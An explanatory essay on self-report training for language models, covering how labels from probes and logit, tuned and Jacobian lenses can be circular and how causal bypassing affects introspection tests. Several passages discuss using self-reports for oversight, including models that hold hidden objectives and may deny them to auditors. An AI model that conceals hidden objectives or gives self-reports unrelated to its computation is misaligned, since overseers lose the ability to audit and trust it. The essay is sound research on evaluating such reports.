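# Circular labels in self-report training: when a model can name its internal state by repeating its output

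## How a model is trained to report its internal state

Self-report training is a form of fine-tuning (further training of a finished language model on a narrower task) that teaches a model to answer questions about its own internal state. "Internal state" means the numbers inside the network while it processes a text, or a quantity computed from them. Researchers can read these numbers directly, so they compute a value from them, treat it as the correct answer (the label), and train the model to match it. The method assumes that the model has to draw on its internal state to match the label. This assumption fails on questions where the label is the word the model was going to output anyway, so a high score on those questions is weak evidence of self-knowledge.

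### Why researchers want such reports

The idea of training models on checkable questions about themselves came from a moral question. In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, Perez and Long (2023) asked whether a language model's statements about itself could ever count as evidence of conscious experience, desire or pain. Such states might give a system moral status, meaning that it deserves consideration for its own sake. We learn about these states in humans mainly by asking, but Perez and Long thought language models' current answers were almost worthless as evidence. A model trained on human writing may output "I am in pain" because people write such sentences, and later training on human ratings can make such statements more or less likely.

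Perez and Long proposed starting with questions about the model that have known answers. Some are easy to check, such as whether the model can access the internet or takes images as input. Others concern ability, such as whether it knows more about topic A or topic B. A third group concerns the network's internal processing, such as whether the model checks for wheels when it decides whether a picture shows a car. There was a small precedent in 2022, when Stephanie Lin and colleagues trained a model to state in words how likely its answers were to be correct. Perez and Long proposed training on many kinds of question, holding some categories back, and testing whether the model could answer those too. If it could, it might also answer questions about pain or desire from its internal state, even though nobody can check those answers. They hoped this would work but said they were not confident.

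Researchers have since added practical motives to the moral one. In *Introspective Interpretability*, Belinda Li (2026) imagines a user who wants to know why a medical model diagnosed acid reflux. Today a serious answer requires specialised tools and access to the network's internals, and the model's own explanation may not match what happened inside it. Li would train the model to give explanations that do match, so that anyone could examine it through an ordinary chat window. For example, if the model leaned towards acid reflux because the user had suggested it, it should report that.

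Oversight is the other practical use. Li hopes that a model with this training could catch a hallucination or an unsafe plan before acting on it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes models that already disclose hidden objectives with high accuracy after such training. Barez and colleagues still rate self-reports as fairly weak evidence. A model can produce a fluent explanation unrelated to its computation, or give a different one when the question is reworded, so they want independent checks on self-reports before anyone relies on them.

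All of this requires correct answers to train on, and in 2023 Perez and Long had none for questions about internal processes. They expected better tools for reading networks to provide them. Such tools now exist for at least some questions, but understanding what kind of answer they provide requires a rough picture of the network.

### Inside the network

Software first splits a text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The models in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) have between 16 and 47 layers and vocabularies of roughly 50,000 to 250,000 tokens.

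Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, so the vector at one token can take in information from the tokens before it. The second part, a small feed-forward network, works on each position separately. Each part computes an update and adds it to the vector instead of overwriting it. The running total at a position is called the residual stream. After any layer, it equals the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. This matters for labels because whatever is in the stream after layer 17 is still part of the sum at the last layer, unless a later layer cancels it.

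After the last layer, the model scores every entry in the vocabulary as a possible next token. Software converts the scores to probabilities, picks a token (usually one with a high score), adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The model computes these scores at every position, even inside the user's message, where the next token is already in the text. A trainer can therefore ask about the model's prediction at any word.

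The numbers in the residual stream mean nothing to a human reader. Researchers have two main ways of turning them into something legible.

A probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, that takes the vector from some layer and predicts a property of the text, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. Researchers train it on examples where they already know the property, and leave the network unchanged. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) credits the method to Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio in 2016. If the probe predicts well, the property is recoverable from the vector, but later layers may never use that information, as Barez and colleagues point out. The probe may also be responding to something that only correlates with the property. For example, a probe for parts of speech can get some answers right from word frequency alone.

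A lens turns the vector from a middle layer into scores over the vocabulary, so its output is words and researchers don't have to choose a property to look for in advance. The simplest version, the logit lens, applies the model's own final scoring step to that vector, which shows roughly what the model would output if the computation stopped at that layer. Barez and colleagues illustrate this with a twelve-layer model that processes the sequence A B C A B. The natural continuation, C, enters the top twenty candidates at layer 6 and climbs to first place at the end.

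The logit lens is crude because middle layers may organise information differently from the last one. The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer, which researchers fit so that the reading comes as close as possible to the model's final output. The Jacobian lens estimates how a small change to the vector at one layer would change the final vectors, averaged over many texts, and uses that estimate to find the words that the current vector tends to promote. According to *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026), a trained lens is meant to recover the eventual output, while the Jacobian lens measures local influence on it. A trained lens is therefore a questionable source of labels for anything other than the output.

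### One training example

In this example, a model with 40 layers processes the unfinished sentence "The capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands is". The sentence and the readings below are invented, but the procedure is essentially the one Geiping uses. At the last token, "is", the model's final scores rank "Paris" first.

The experimenter applies a lens to the residual stream at the token "is" after layer 17 and uses the highest-scoring word as the label. In a new message in the conversation, the experimenter then asks the model, in ordinary language, which word ranked highest in its internal state at "is" at layer 17. Many of Geiping's questions take this form. Others ask for the third-ranked word or for a number, such as the entropy of the prediction (a measure of how widely the probability spreads over possible next tokens). The question quotes the token to identify the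 position and, if the token occurs twice, specifies which occurrence.

The model answers "Paris", or "France", or something else, and the experimenter compares the answer with the label using a loss, a number that is smaller the more probability the model gave the label at the answer position. An optimiser then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Geiping does this in two stages. In the first, the answer follows a fixed template, and most of the loss depends on the one slot where the label belongs. In the second, the model answers in free conversation, and the loss covers only the answer itself, not the words around it. A separate penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour so that it does not lose its other abilities. The training repeats these steps over many texts, tokens and layers. Geiping's models learn to answer a good share of the questions, though they hardly learn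 to answer some kinds at all.

The model could get the answer from the state. While it computes its reply, attention in layer 18 can draw on the layer-17 vector at "is", and training could in principle teach the model to retrieve that vector and translate it into a word. But attention in the upper layers can also draw on vectors from later layers at the same position, where "Paris" is almost settled as the next word. The sentence itself is also available throughout.

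Suppose the lens decodes layer 17 as "Paris", so the label is "Paris". A model that has learned only to repeat its own prediction answers "Paris", and so does a model that uses layer 17 to answer. The experimenter sees a correct report about layer 17 in both cases. If both models give the word the same probability, they get the same loss, so training doesn't favour using layer 17 over repeating the prediction. Repeating is probably easier to learn, since the network has already computed the word to continue the sentence.

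If the reading were "France", the repeating model would get this item wrong. That reading is quite possible, because the network may well work out the country before the city, and *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* notes that the Jacobian lens can pick up intermediate steps that never appear in the answer. But a correct answer of "France" would not show that the model had consulted layer 17, because anyone who reads the sentence can guess the intermediate step. Li has a similar worry about labels that record which input words matter most to a prediction. In "Paris is the capital of", the words "Paris" and "capital" obviously matter more than "the", and a model can learn to pick them out without access to its own computation.

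Perez and Long anticipated part of this problem. They wanted to prevent a model from "observing its own outputs", for example by generating many answers on a topic and judging its competence from them. They suggested limiting the computation available to the model, for instance by allowing less step-by-step reasoning before it replies. This would work against the strategy in their example, but it wouldn't stop the model from repeating "Paris", because the model needs no written reasoning to repeat a word that it computed in a single pass through the sentence.

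Mistaking that kind of score for self-knowledge could cause real harm. An auditor might accept a model's statement that it has no hidden objective, although Barez and colleagues hold that self-report alone can never establish this. People might also misjudge a system's moral status, either by making sacrifices for one that feels nothing or by trusting one that has feelings when it denies them.

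## What makes a label circular

*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) represents one run of a language model as x → h → y, where a text x produces internal states h, which produce an output y. Self-report training adds a label z and the model's later report r. The experimenter computes $z = g(h_l)$, where $h_l$ is the state after some layer l and g is a probe or a lens. The loss rewards any r that matches z, whether or not the model used $h_l$ to produce it.

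### Matching the label without the state

Sometimes a model can work out the label from the prompt. Suppose a probe at layer 17 classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and the experimenter uses the probe's output as the label. The model can then answer by judging the review, as any reader could. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that simple classifiers could predict several published labels from the input alone.

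A model can also score well by relying on base rates. Tang and colleagues train models to report whether a feature of a sparse autoencoder is active at a given token. A sparse autoencoder describes an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Such features fire on fewer than 1 per cent of tokens, so a model that always answers "inactive" is right more than 99 per cent of the time. Tang and colleagues therefore use balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on active and inactive cases and gives the constant answer only 50 per cent.

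"Output" can mean either the emitted token or the output distribution. The emitted token is the word that the software picked and added to the text, so anyone with the transcript can read it. The output distribution is the set of probabilities for all possible next words, which the transcript doesn't show. The model can still access it, because ordinary next-token prediction recomputes it at every earlier token and attention can carry it to the answer.

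An outsider may therefore fail at a question that the model answers by copying. Geiping points out that when the model did not write the passage, even its top prediction is hard to observe from outside. If the layer-17 label is that top prediction, the model can succeed where the outsider fails without using anything specific to layer 17. The outsider's failure rules out the transcript as the source of the answer, but not the output distribution.

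"Without the state" still allows the state to affect the report through the output. In the Eiffel Tower example, layer 17 helps produce the final prediction, so a model that repeats "Paris" depends causally on layer 17, but only through that prediction. If the vector at layer 17 changed so that the lens read "France" while the final prediction stayed at "Paris", the model would still answer "Paris". So a label is circular when a reporter could match it from x, y and base rates, with $h_l$ contributing nothing beyond its effect on y.

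### Predictable by whom?

Read literally, the words "could match it from x" would make every label circular. A network with fixed weights is deterministic until the software samples a token, and that token then becomes part of the text. The text and the weights together fix every activation and therefore every label, so someone with the weights and enough computing power could work out any z from x.

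Standard information theory doesn't help here. It measures how much one quantity reveals about another by their mutual information, and by the data processing inequality, no computation on the sentence x can increase its mutual information with the label z. The activations at layer 17 are computed from the sentence, so they can never contain more information about the label than the sentence does.

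Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use intercepted messages to show what this measure leaves out. An encrypted message has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would decrypt it, but it is useless to anyone who can't break the code. They propose measuring information relative to a predictive family V, meaning the set of prediction rules that an observer is allowed to use. The remaining uncertainty about z is the loss of the best rule in the family:

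$$H_V(z \mid x) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](z)\right]$$

The usable information in x about z is how much seeing x lowers uncertainty about z when predictions must use a rule from the family V, $H_V(z) - H_V(z \mid x)$. If V contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information. If V is smaller, computation can create usable information, as decryption does. The layers of a network do something similar when they turn a sentence into a vector from which a linear probe can read z.

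A claim that nobody can predict a label from the text is incomplete until it specifies the predictors, because a linear classifier on word embeddings might fail where a second language model succeeds. The definition of strict privileged access in *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) does not specify the predictor. Under that definition, a model has strict privileged access to a quantity if its internal states encode it but an observer with only the input and output texts "cannot reliably recover it". Whether an observer can recover it depends on how capable the observer is.

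Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, count a process as introspection if it gives more reliable information about internal states than an outsider "without special knowledge of the situation" could get with the same amount of computation or less. Only the amount of computation counts, so the speed of the outsider's hardware doesn't matter.

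*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), by Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan, defends a "lightweight" conception of introspection. On that view, a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. Song and colleagues object that this would count someone as introspecting if they woke up, looked at a thermometer reading taken while they slept and concluded that they had a fever. A model that repeats "Paris" would also qualify, since layer 17 helped to cause the prediction.

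Comşa and Shanahan's example was a model that wrote a sentence about elephants and then judged whether its sampling temperature was high or low. Temperature controls how often the software picks less likely words. Song and colleagues repeated this with four GPT and Gemini models, varying the subject and asking for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second study, models judging their own sentences did no better than other models that saw the same prompt and sentence, and neither group did better than chance. But temperature is an unusually hard case because software applies it to the scores after the network has computed them, so the network may have no trace of it except the words themselves. The result is good evidence against temperature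 reports but weaker evidence about reports of states inside the layers.

The standard that compares computation also depends heavily on the phrase about special knowledge. In the Eiffel Tower example, an outsider with a copy of the 40-layer model's weights can run the sentence through the first 17 layers and apply the lens. The model's own route runs all 40 layers on both the sentence and the question, so no report about layer 17 could take less computation than the outsider's method. The standard is only useful if the outsider doesn't have the weights. Geiping mentions the related option of restricting the outsider's information instead of its computation, for example by withholding the training data or the random starting weights.

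In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and trained a stronger second model on examples of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted itself better on new questions than the second model did, which they took as evidence of privileged access. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a counterargument: models are better at predicting models that resemble them, and every model resembles itself most. A stronger model with a different architecture may predict less accurately for that reason alone. A fairer comparison would use a close relative of the first model, with the same transcript and the same number of labelled examples.

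### How much is left for the state

Once the predictors are settled, circularity becomes a matter of degree, and a method from research on probes shows how to measure it. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, wanted to know what a layer adds to information that is already available from a simpler source. The usual method trained one probe on the layer's vector h and another on a baseline B, such as the embedding of the word by itself, and subtracted the scores:

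$$\mathrm{Perf}(h) - \mathrm{Perf}(B)$$

This can mislead. Imagine a layer that encodes a word's part of speech only when the word alone doesn't settle it. Such words are fairly rare, so the baseline probe scores higher and the difference is negative, even though the layer holds exactly the information that the baseline lacks. Hewitt and colleagues give both probes the baseline and add the layer to only one of them, with zeros filling the gap in the other:

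$$\mathrm{Perf}([B; h]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B; 0])$$

Conditional probing changed a finding about RoBERTa, a 2019 language model. Under the older subtraction, information about parts of speech appeared to fade in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available from the word itself faded, while the rest persisted into deeper layers.

For self-reports, B should contain everything the reporter could use instead of the state, namely the text, the output and the base rates. The experimenter computed z from $h_l$, so a predictor that has $h_l$ and the probe or lens has no uncertainty about z. The state can therefore add at most $H_V(z \mid B)$, the uncertainty about z that remains given B. If this is zero, the label is fully circular for the predictors in V.

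Suppose a yes-or-no label is "yes" half the time and matches the output on 90 per cent of items, with the mismatches split evenly between the two answers. The label has one bit of uncertainty to begin with. Knowing the output reduces that to about 0.47 bits, and knowing the text may reduce it further. A report can show access to the state only by reducing the uncertainty that remains, however accurate it is on the whole set.

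A label can have a large remainder and still be uninteresting. For example, a label taken from a random direction in activation space would be hard to guess, but a report about it might be useless.

### Double dipping, leakage and causal bypassing

Neuroscientists have used "circular" for a different mistake, using the same data to select what to analyse and then to analyse it. In 2009 Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues warned against this "double dipping" in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*. In one demonstration, they used all their brain scans to select small regions that responded differently between conditions, then trained a classifier on half the scans and tested it on the other half. It identified which task people were doing and what kind of picture they were seeing with over 90 per cent accuracy, but the same procedure gave equivalent results on random numbers. When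 they selected regions without using the test data, accuracy fell to chance for the random numbers and for the task in the real scans, and to about 75 per cent for the kind of picture. Of 134 brain-imaging papers they checked from five leading journals in 2008, 57 contained at least one circular analysis.

Independent data doesn't fix a circular label. If the lens reading at layer 17 matches the output on nine texts in ten, it will probably match at the same rate on the next thousand texts from the same source. Independent data does fix double dipping, which is using the same data to select a pattern and to test it, because the selected pattern is partly noise and noise doesn't repeat.

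In *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, Rubinov (2023) describes a closer parallel, circular analysis of knowledge, in which a researcher tests a new feature against a null model that omits facts already known to explain it. His joke example is "cosmicity", the resemblance of a complex system to the universe. The brain would score highly because it also has billions of interacting parts spread through space, but what we already know about its structure explains the score. Similarly, a self-report score that beats chance may reflect only the model's output, because a comparison with chance doesn't control for that output.

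*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) defines data leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and its target that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. The link between a label and the output is usually not spurious in this sense, because the network itself produces the link and it persists in ordinary use. But sampling can exaggerate the link, for example when a trainer uses only easy factual sentences, on which the layers may agree unusually often.

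Causal bypassing occurs when a model's self-report is accurate but doesn't depend on the state it describes. Morris and Plunkett named it in 2025, in *tests of llm introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, when discussing experiments in which researchers change an internal state and check whether the report changes with it. Suppose researchers fine-tune a model to take more risks, and it then describes itself as risk-seeking. The fine-tuning may have produced the behaviour and the description separately. Morris and Plunkett compare this to a person who correctly says that they are using a mental shortcut because they once read that most people use it.

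Morris and Plunkett at first thought that an experiment by Jack Lindsey avoided bypassing. Lindsey had added a vector for some concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Morris and Plunkett reasoned that a vector for capital letters, for example, is unrelated to injection, so a correct "yes" must have come through the altered state. A commenter replied that the vector might make text about the concept more likely, and "yes" is a natural way to begin such text. Lindsey then changed the prompt so that the model would name a concept whichever answer it gave, and got similar results. The commenter accepted this as decent evidence for Lindsey's interpretation but still urged caution, and Morris and Plunkett added a note to their post that the experiment might not avoid bypassing.

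A report can be independent of the internal state even when the label is hard to predict from the text or the output. Tang and colleagues trained models to report the activation of single neurons, which few outsiders could guess from the text. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reports followed the natural values closely. But when the experimenters replaced the value during the run, reports on neurons in late layers did no better than chance at most token positions. The models must have used something else that varies with the neuron, possibly other activations at the same token. The reverse can also happen. A model might use its state at layer 17 on an item where repeating "Paris" would have scored just as well. Its report then depends on the state, but the label is still circular because the score can't distinguish that report from repetition.

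### When the label ought to agree with the output

Correlation between a label and the output is not a fault in itself. Suppose a model has an internal state that tracks how likely its answer is to be right, and this state influences whether it hedges. A label that measures the state will then correlate with the hedging. Discarding every label that correlates with the output would leave mostly labels for states that have little effect on behaviour, which auditors have the least reason to care about.

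A label can be partly circular, because circularity is defined by how much of the label the output determines. Suppose a model answers a question about Australia's capital with "Canberra", and a probe gives its confidence state a value of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The word "Canberra" doesn't distinguish 0.7 from 0.99. A reader can narrow the value down from the difficulty of the question, and perhaps further from the output distribution. But the probability of "Canberra" as the next word is not the same as confidence in the answer, since a model that is quite sure may still divide its probability between "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra". The output therefore determines only part of this label, and the informative items are those where the state's value differs from the one a reader would infer from the text and the distribution.

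Judging the label this way can miss a model's access to its confidence state. If the distribution reflected that state perfectly, nothing would remain after conditioning on the distribution, even for a model that did read the state. A remainder of zero therefore means that these items cannot show whether the model has access to the state.

Correlation is also weak evidence of introspection. Singh and colleagues note that confidence can track accuracy without any self-monitoring. A clear photograph makes a viewer both more likely to answer correctly and more confident, and the quality of the evidence explains both effects. They hold that even privileged access is not enough for introspection in the strong sense. Sentiment analysis, like everything else a language model does, reads the network's hidden states, but nobody thinks it shows the model examining its own representation of sentiment.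 They require the report to come from a further representation that is about the first one. A non-circular label meets the demand for privileged access but not the demand for this further representation.

When a model is asked to report the top-ranked word after the last layer, the state it is reporting is the output distribution. Repeating the prediction is what the question asks for, so the distribution no longer belongs in the baseline B, though the text and the emitted tokens still do. If the model wrote the passage and the software always picked the top-ranked word, the answer is in the transcript and the label is circular. If a user wrote the passage, the transcript shows the user's next word instead of the model's prediction, so the report may contain something that the transcript doesn't. This depends on how predictable the sentence is, since almost any language model would predict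 "Paris" after the one about the Eiffel Tower. On a less predictable sentence, a correct answer is reasonable evidence of access to the final prediction. It would still be weak evidence of access to layer 17, even if the lens showed the same word there.

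## How much of the output is built into each kind of label

If a lens at layer 17 and the final prediction both give "Paris", the agreement may come from the text, from the network, or from the way the experimenter computed the label. Some labeling methods guarantee agreement with the output at certain layers, and others reward it. An experimenter can tell whether a method does either from the label's formula, before training anything.

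### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens applies the model's final scoring step to $h_l$, the vector after layer l. That step normalises the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_l))$$

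The lens and the output distribution are therefore identical at the last layer, where the vector is $h_L$. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026), a study of why models use words that the user has forbidden, confirmed this for every one of its prompts.

At earlier layers the overlap is partial, and for a common kind of model it has an exact form. Rana's model normalises a vector by dividing it by its root-mean-square size, rms(h), and multiplying each entry by a fixed weight. Write $z_l(X)$ for the score that the logit lens gives token X after layer l. Since the last vector is $h_l$ plus every later update, the final score is

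$$z_L(X) = \frac{\mathrm{rms}(h_l)}{\mathrm{rms}(h_L)}\,z_l(X) + \sum_{k>l} c_k(X)$$

where $c_k(X)$ is the amount that layer k's update adds to the score of X. The score behind a layer-17 label is thus one of the terms that add up to the final score. It counts for less if the vector has grown a lot by the last layer, and later layers can cancel it.

Rana found such a cancellation in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. Rana asked the model for one-word answers but forbade the obvious one, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. On some prompts, the forbidden word would have had a probability of at least 0.8 without the ban. When the model obeyed on these prompts, the word's final probability was 0.22, compared with 0.93 without the ban. Under the logit lens, the forbidden word's probability typically peaked around layer 25 when the model obeyed, and then fell. A label from layer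 25 could therefore name a word that the last two layers suppressed.

The tuned lens has a closer link to the output. Its correction at each layer consists of a matrix $A_l$ and a constant vector $b_l$, called the bias:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_l h_l + b_l))$$

Researchers choose $A_l$ and $b_l$ to minimise the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's distribution. KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are the same. The better the fit, the less the label can differ from the output. By Pinsker's inequality, an average divergence of 0.02 nats means that the probabilities the lens and the output give to any word differ by at most 0.1 on average over texts. A reporter that copied the output would then get nearly every label right wherever the output gave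 one word a much higher probability than any other.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compared the three lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. One question had the answer "red" and the unspoken intermediate step "Mars". As depth increased, the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38 per cent of the way through the network. Intermediate steps such as "Mars" sometimes appeared lower in its ranking, where a label based on the top word would miss them.

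In roughly the first third of the network, Gurnee and colleagues found that the matrix $A_l$ did almost nothing, and that the tuned lens predicted the output better than the logit lens only because of its bias. The bias is the same for every text, so this advantage reflects which tokens are common. A reporter could therefore match much of it by guessing from base rates, whereas the problem with tuned-lens labels from later layers is that a reporter could copy the output.

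### The Jacobian lens

Researchers compute the matrix for the Jacobian lens from the network's own derivatives instead of fitting it to the output. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change, in this case those of a final vector with respect to $h_l$. Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions t in a passage, over all positions t′ from t onwards, and over 1,000 passages that resemble pretraining text:

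$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{passage}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right]$$

$$\mathrm{JacobianLens}(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_l h_l))$$

If $J_l$ were the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

Part of the output at the same position is built into this average. When t′ equals t, the residual stream carries $h_l$ forward to the last layer, so the Jacobian is the identity matrix plus the effect of the later layers. Near the end of the network, few layers remain, so $J_l$ approaches the identity and all three lenses give the next-token prediction. When t′ is later than t, the Jacobian measures the vector's effect on words the model might produce later. A high score for "spider" means that, across many texts, vectors like this one tend to make the model say "spider" now or later. Gurnee and colleagues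 also tried using only the same position or only later ones, and their main results held up.

No step in the procedure rewards agreement with the prediction on a particular text. When Gurnee and colleagues measured how well each lens predicted the next token, the Jacobian lens did worst, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) applied the Jacobian lens to six open models. They likewise warn against treating its scores as a next-token prediction, and describe them as content that the model could put into words.

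Gurnee and colleagues go further. They claim that the words in the lens are neither echoes of the input nor predictions of the next token, but name concepts that the model is reasoning with. One of their prompts asks for the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs". In the middle layers the lens gives "spider", a word found in neither the prompt nor the answer, "8". To test whether the model used this concept, they exchanged it for "ant". Each row of $W_U J_l$ is a direction in the residual stream that belongs to one token. They put the rows for "spider" and "ant" into a matrix V, used its pseudoinverse to compute how much of each direction the vector contained, $c = V^{+}h$, and swapped the two amounts to get c′:

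$$h_{\text{new}} = h + V(c' - c)$$

The model then answered "6". Across 50 questions of this type, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping the concept took effect a median of about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the answer itself. If the concept swap had worked only because the direction for "spider" contained some of the direction for "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth, so this explanation is unlikely.

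In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens directions at every position across a band of layers, except those for tokens among the ten most likely outputs. In the heaviest version, accuracy on the multi-step questions fell to nearly zero, while performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification barely fell. Because of that exception, the loss of the answer word can't easily explain the drop.

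These experiments are good evidence that the lens can give words that the model uses and that differ from its output. They don't measure how often this happens on ordinary text, because every question had an intermediate step that appeared in neither the input nor the answer. In other cases, the lens often gives the same word as the output. When Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and name it, the lens gave "Soccer" just before the model wrote it. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that next-token predictions sometimes appear in the middle layers too. A trainer who samples sentences at random may find that the label equals the output on many of them, and would need to count them to know how many.

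### What the Jacobian lens guarantees

Gurnee and colleagues use "J-space" for the activations that a small number of lens directions can express. They compare it to the global workspace, from the theory that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many processes at once. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop that theory, discuss the work in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published. They write that reportability is "the very thing the J-space was built to capture". The lens selects directions for their effect on words, so it is expected that those directions affect words. In their account, the discovery was that the model also uses those directions in flexible reasoning.

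Gurnee and colleagues found that later parts of the network respond unusually strongly and broadly to lens directions. In the same collection, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long think selection may explain part of this finding too. A method that selects directions by their effects should be expected to find ones with large effects, they point out, even if those directions work in different ways and have little else in common. They don't think the finding is trivial, because nobody could have predicted the full set of effects from the definition. A third commentary, by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model.

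Selection for large effects does not easily explain why some swaps changed one task but not another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the question. The model then said that the passage was in French, and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. If lens directions had large effects on everything, the continuation should have changed too. But they did not make the swap at the passage's own tokens, so the model could still get the language from there. The experiment suggests that naming a language and writing in it use different routes, but it doesn't show that the route for writing avoids the lens directions everywhere.

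The lens selects words that the model's state tends to bring into later text. This complicates self-report training because a self-report is later text, so the model may lean towards answering with the lens's word without any training. For example, Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens gave "orange", while the next token was "edly". A reporter that copied the output there would get the label wrong. If the model answered "orange" because of this leaning, its answer would depend on its state, though a reader who saw the instruction might guess the same word.

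Such a success would be little evidence of whether the model can report the rest of its state. Gurnee and colleagues split the activation pattern for a concept into a part that lens directions could express and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the pattern's variance. When they swapped it for the corresponding part of another concept's pattern, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder at the same strength did this in 5 per cent. Training might make more of the remainder reportable, but a trainer who uses only Jacobian-lens labels would not find out whether it does.

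### Probes and other directions

A linear probe multiplies each number in $h_l$ by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h_l + b)$$

The probe's weights w define a direction in the residual stream. How much of the output is built into the probe depends mainly on what the researcher trained it to predict.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on people's ratings of film reviews as positive or negative. The training doesn't use the model's output, but the probe may still learn to predict it. If the prompt ends with "Is this review positive? Answer:" and the model answers correctly 95 per cent of the time, then the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" already sorts 95 per cent of the reviews correctly. A linear probe on the last layer can learn that difference, and its label is then the answer the model is about to give. On reviews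 that the model gets wrong, a probe that matches the people's ratings must be using something besides the model's answer, while one that matches the model's answer is probably copying the output.

Researchers who want to know the model's opinion, whether or not it is right, can train the probe on the model's own answers instead. The output is then the training target, and at the last layer the match can be perfect. Let u be the row of $W_U$ for "Yes" minus the row for "No", with each entry multiplied by the fixed weight from the final normalisation. If the model always picks whichever of the two words scores higher, it answers "Yes" exactly when

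$$u \cdot h_L > 0$$

A probe with w = u and b = 0 therefore reproduces every answer. At earlier layers, such a probe is effectively a tuned lens for two words.

Gurnee and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to extend their method to longer words. The Jacobian lens has one direction per token, so for "photosynthesis" it gives only the fragment "phot". For each of about 12,700 common words, they had a model write passages for which the word was the natural next word, and averaged the activations at the end of those passages. They then computed the direction that best separates these contexts from the others:

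$$t_w = (\Sigma_l + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

Here $\mu_w$ is the average for the word, $\mu$ is the average over all words, $\Sigma_l$ describes how the activations vary together, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. This "template lens" recovered long words much better than the Jacobian lens. But like the tuned lens, it sometimes gave the final answer too early and missed the intermediate step. Gurnee and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the template and tuned lenses both fit a linear predictor of the output.

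A researcher can measure how closely a probe matches the output by comparing w with an output direction such as u or, at an earlier layer, with its Jacobian lens counterpart, $J_l^{\top}u$. The simplest comparison is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.016, so a value of 0.2 would be far from chance.

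Cosine similarity can still mislead, because it ignores how activations vary across texts. The correlation between the two readings takes this into account:

$$\mathrm{corr} = \frac{w^{\top}\Sigma_l u}{\sqrt{(w^{\top}\Sigma_l w)(u^{\top}\Sigma_l u)}}$$

Two directions at right angles have a cosine of 0, but their readings can have a correlation of 0.9 if activations along the two tend to rise and fall together. Similar directions can also give different labels. Roughly between 38 and 58 per cent of the way through Sonnet 4.5, the cosine between the logit lens's and the Jacobian lens's directions for the same token rose to around 0.7, but the two lenses' top words seldom matched. For a circular label, the correlation over the training texts matters more than the angle, because a reporter needs only the readings to agree.

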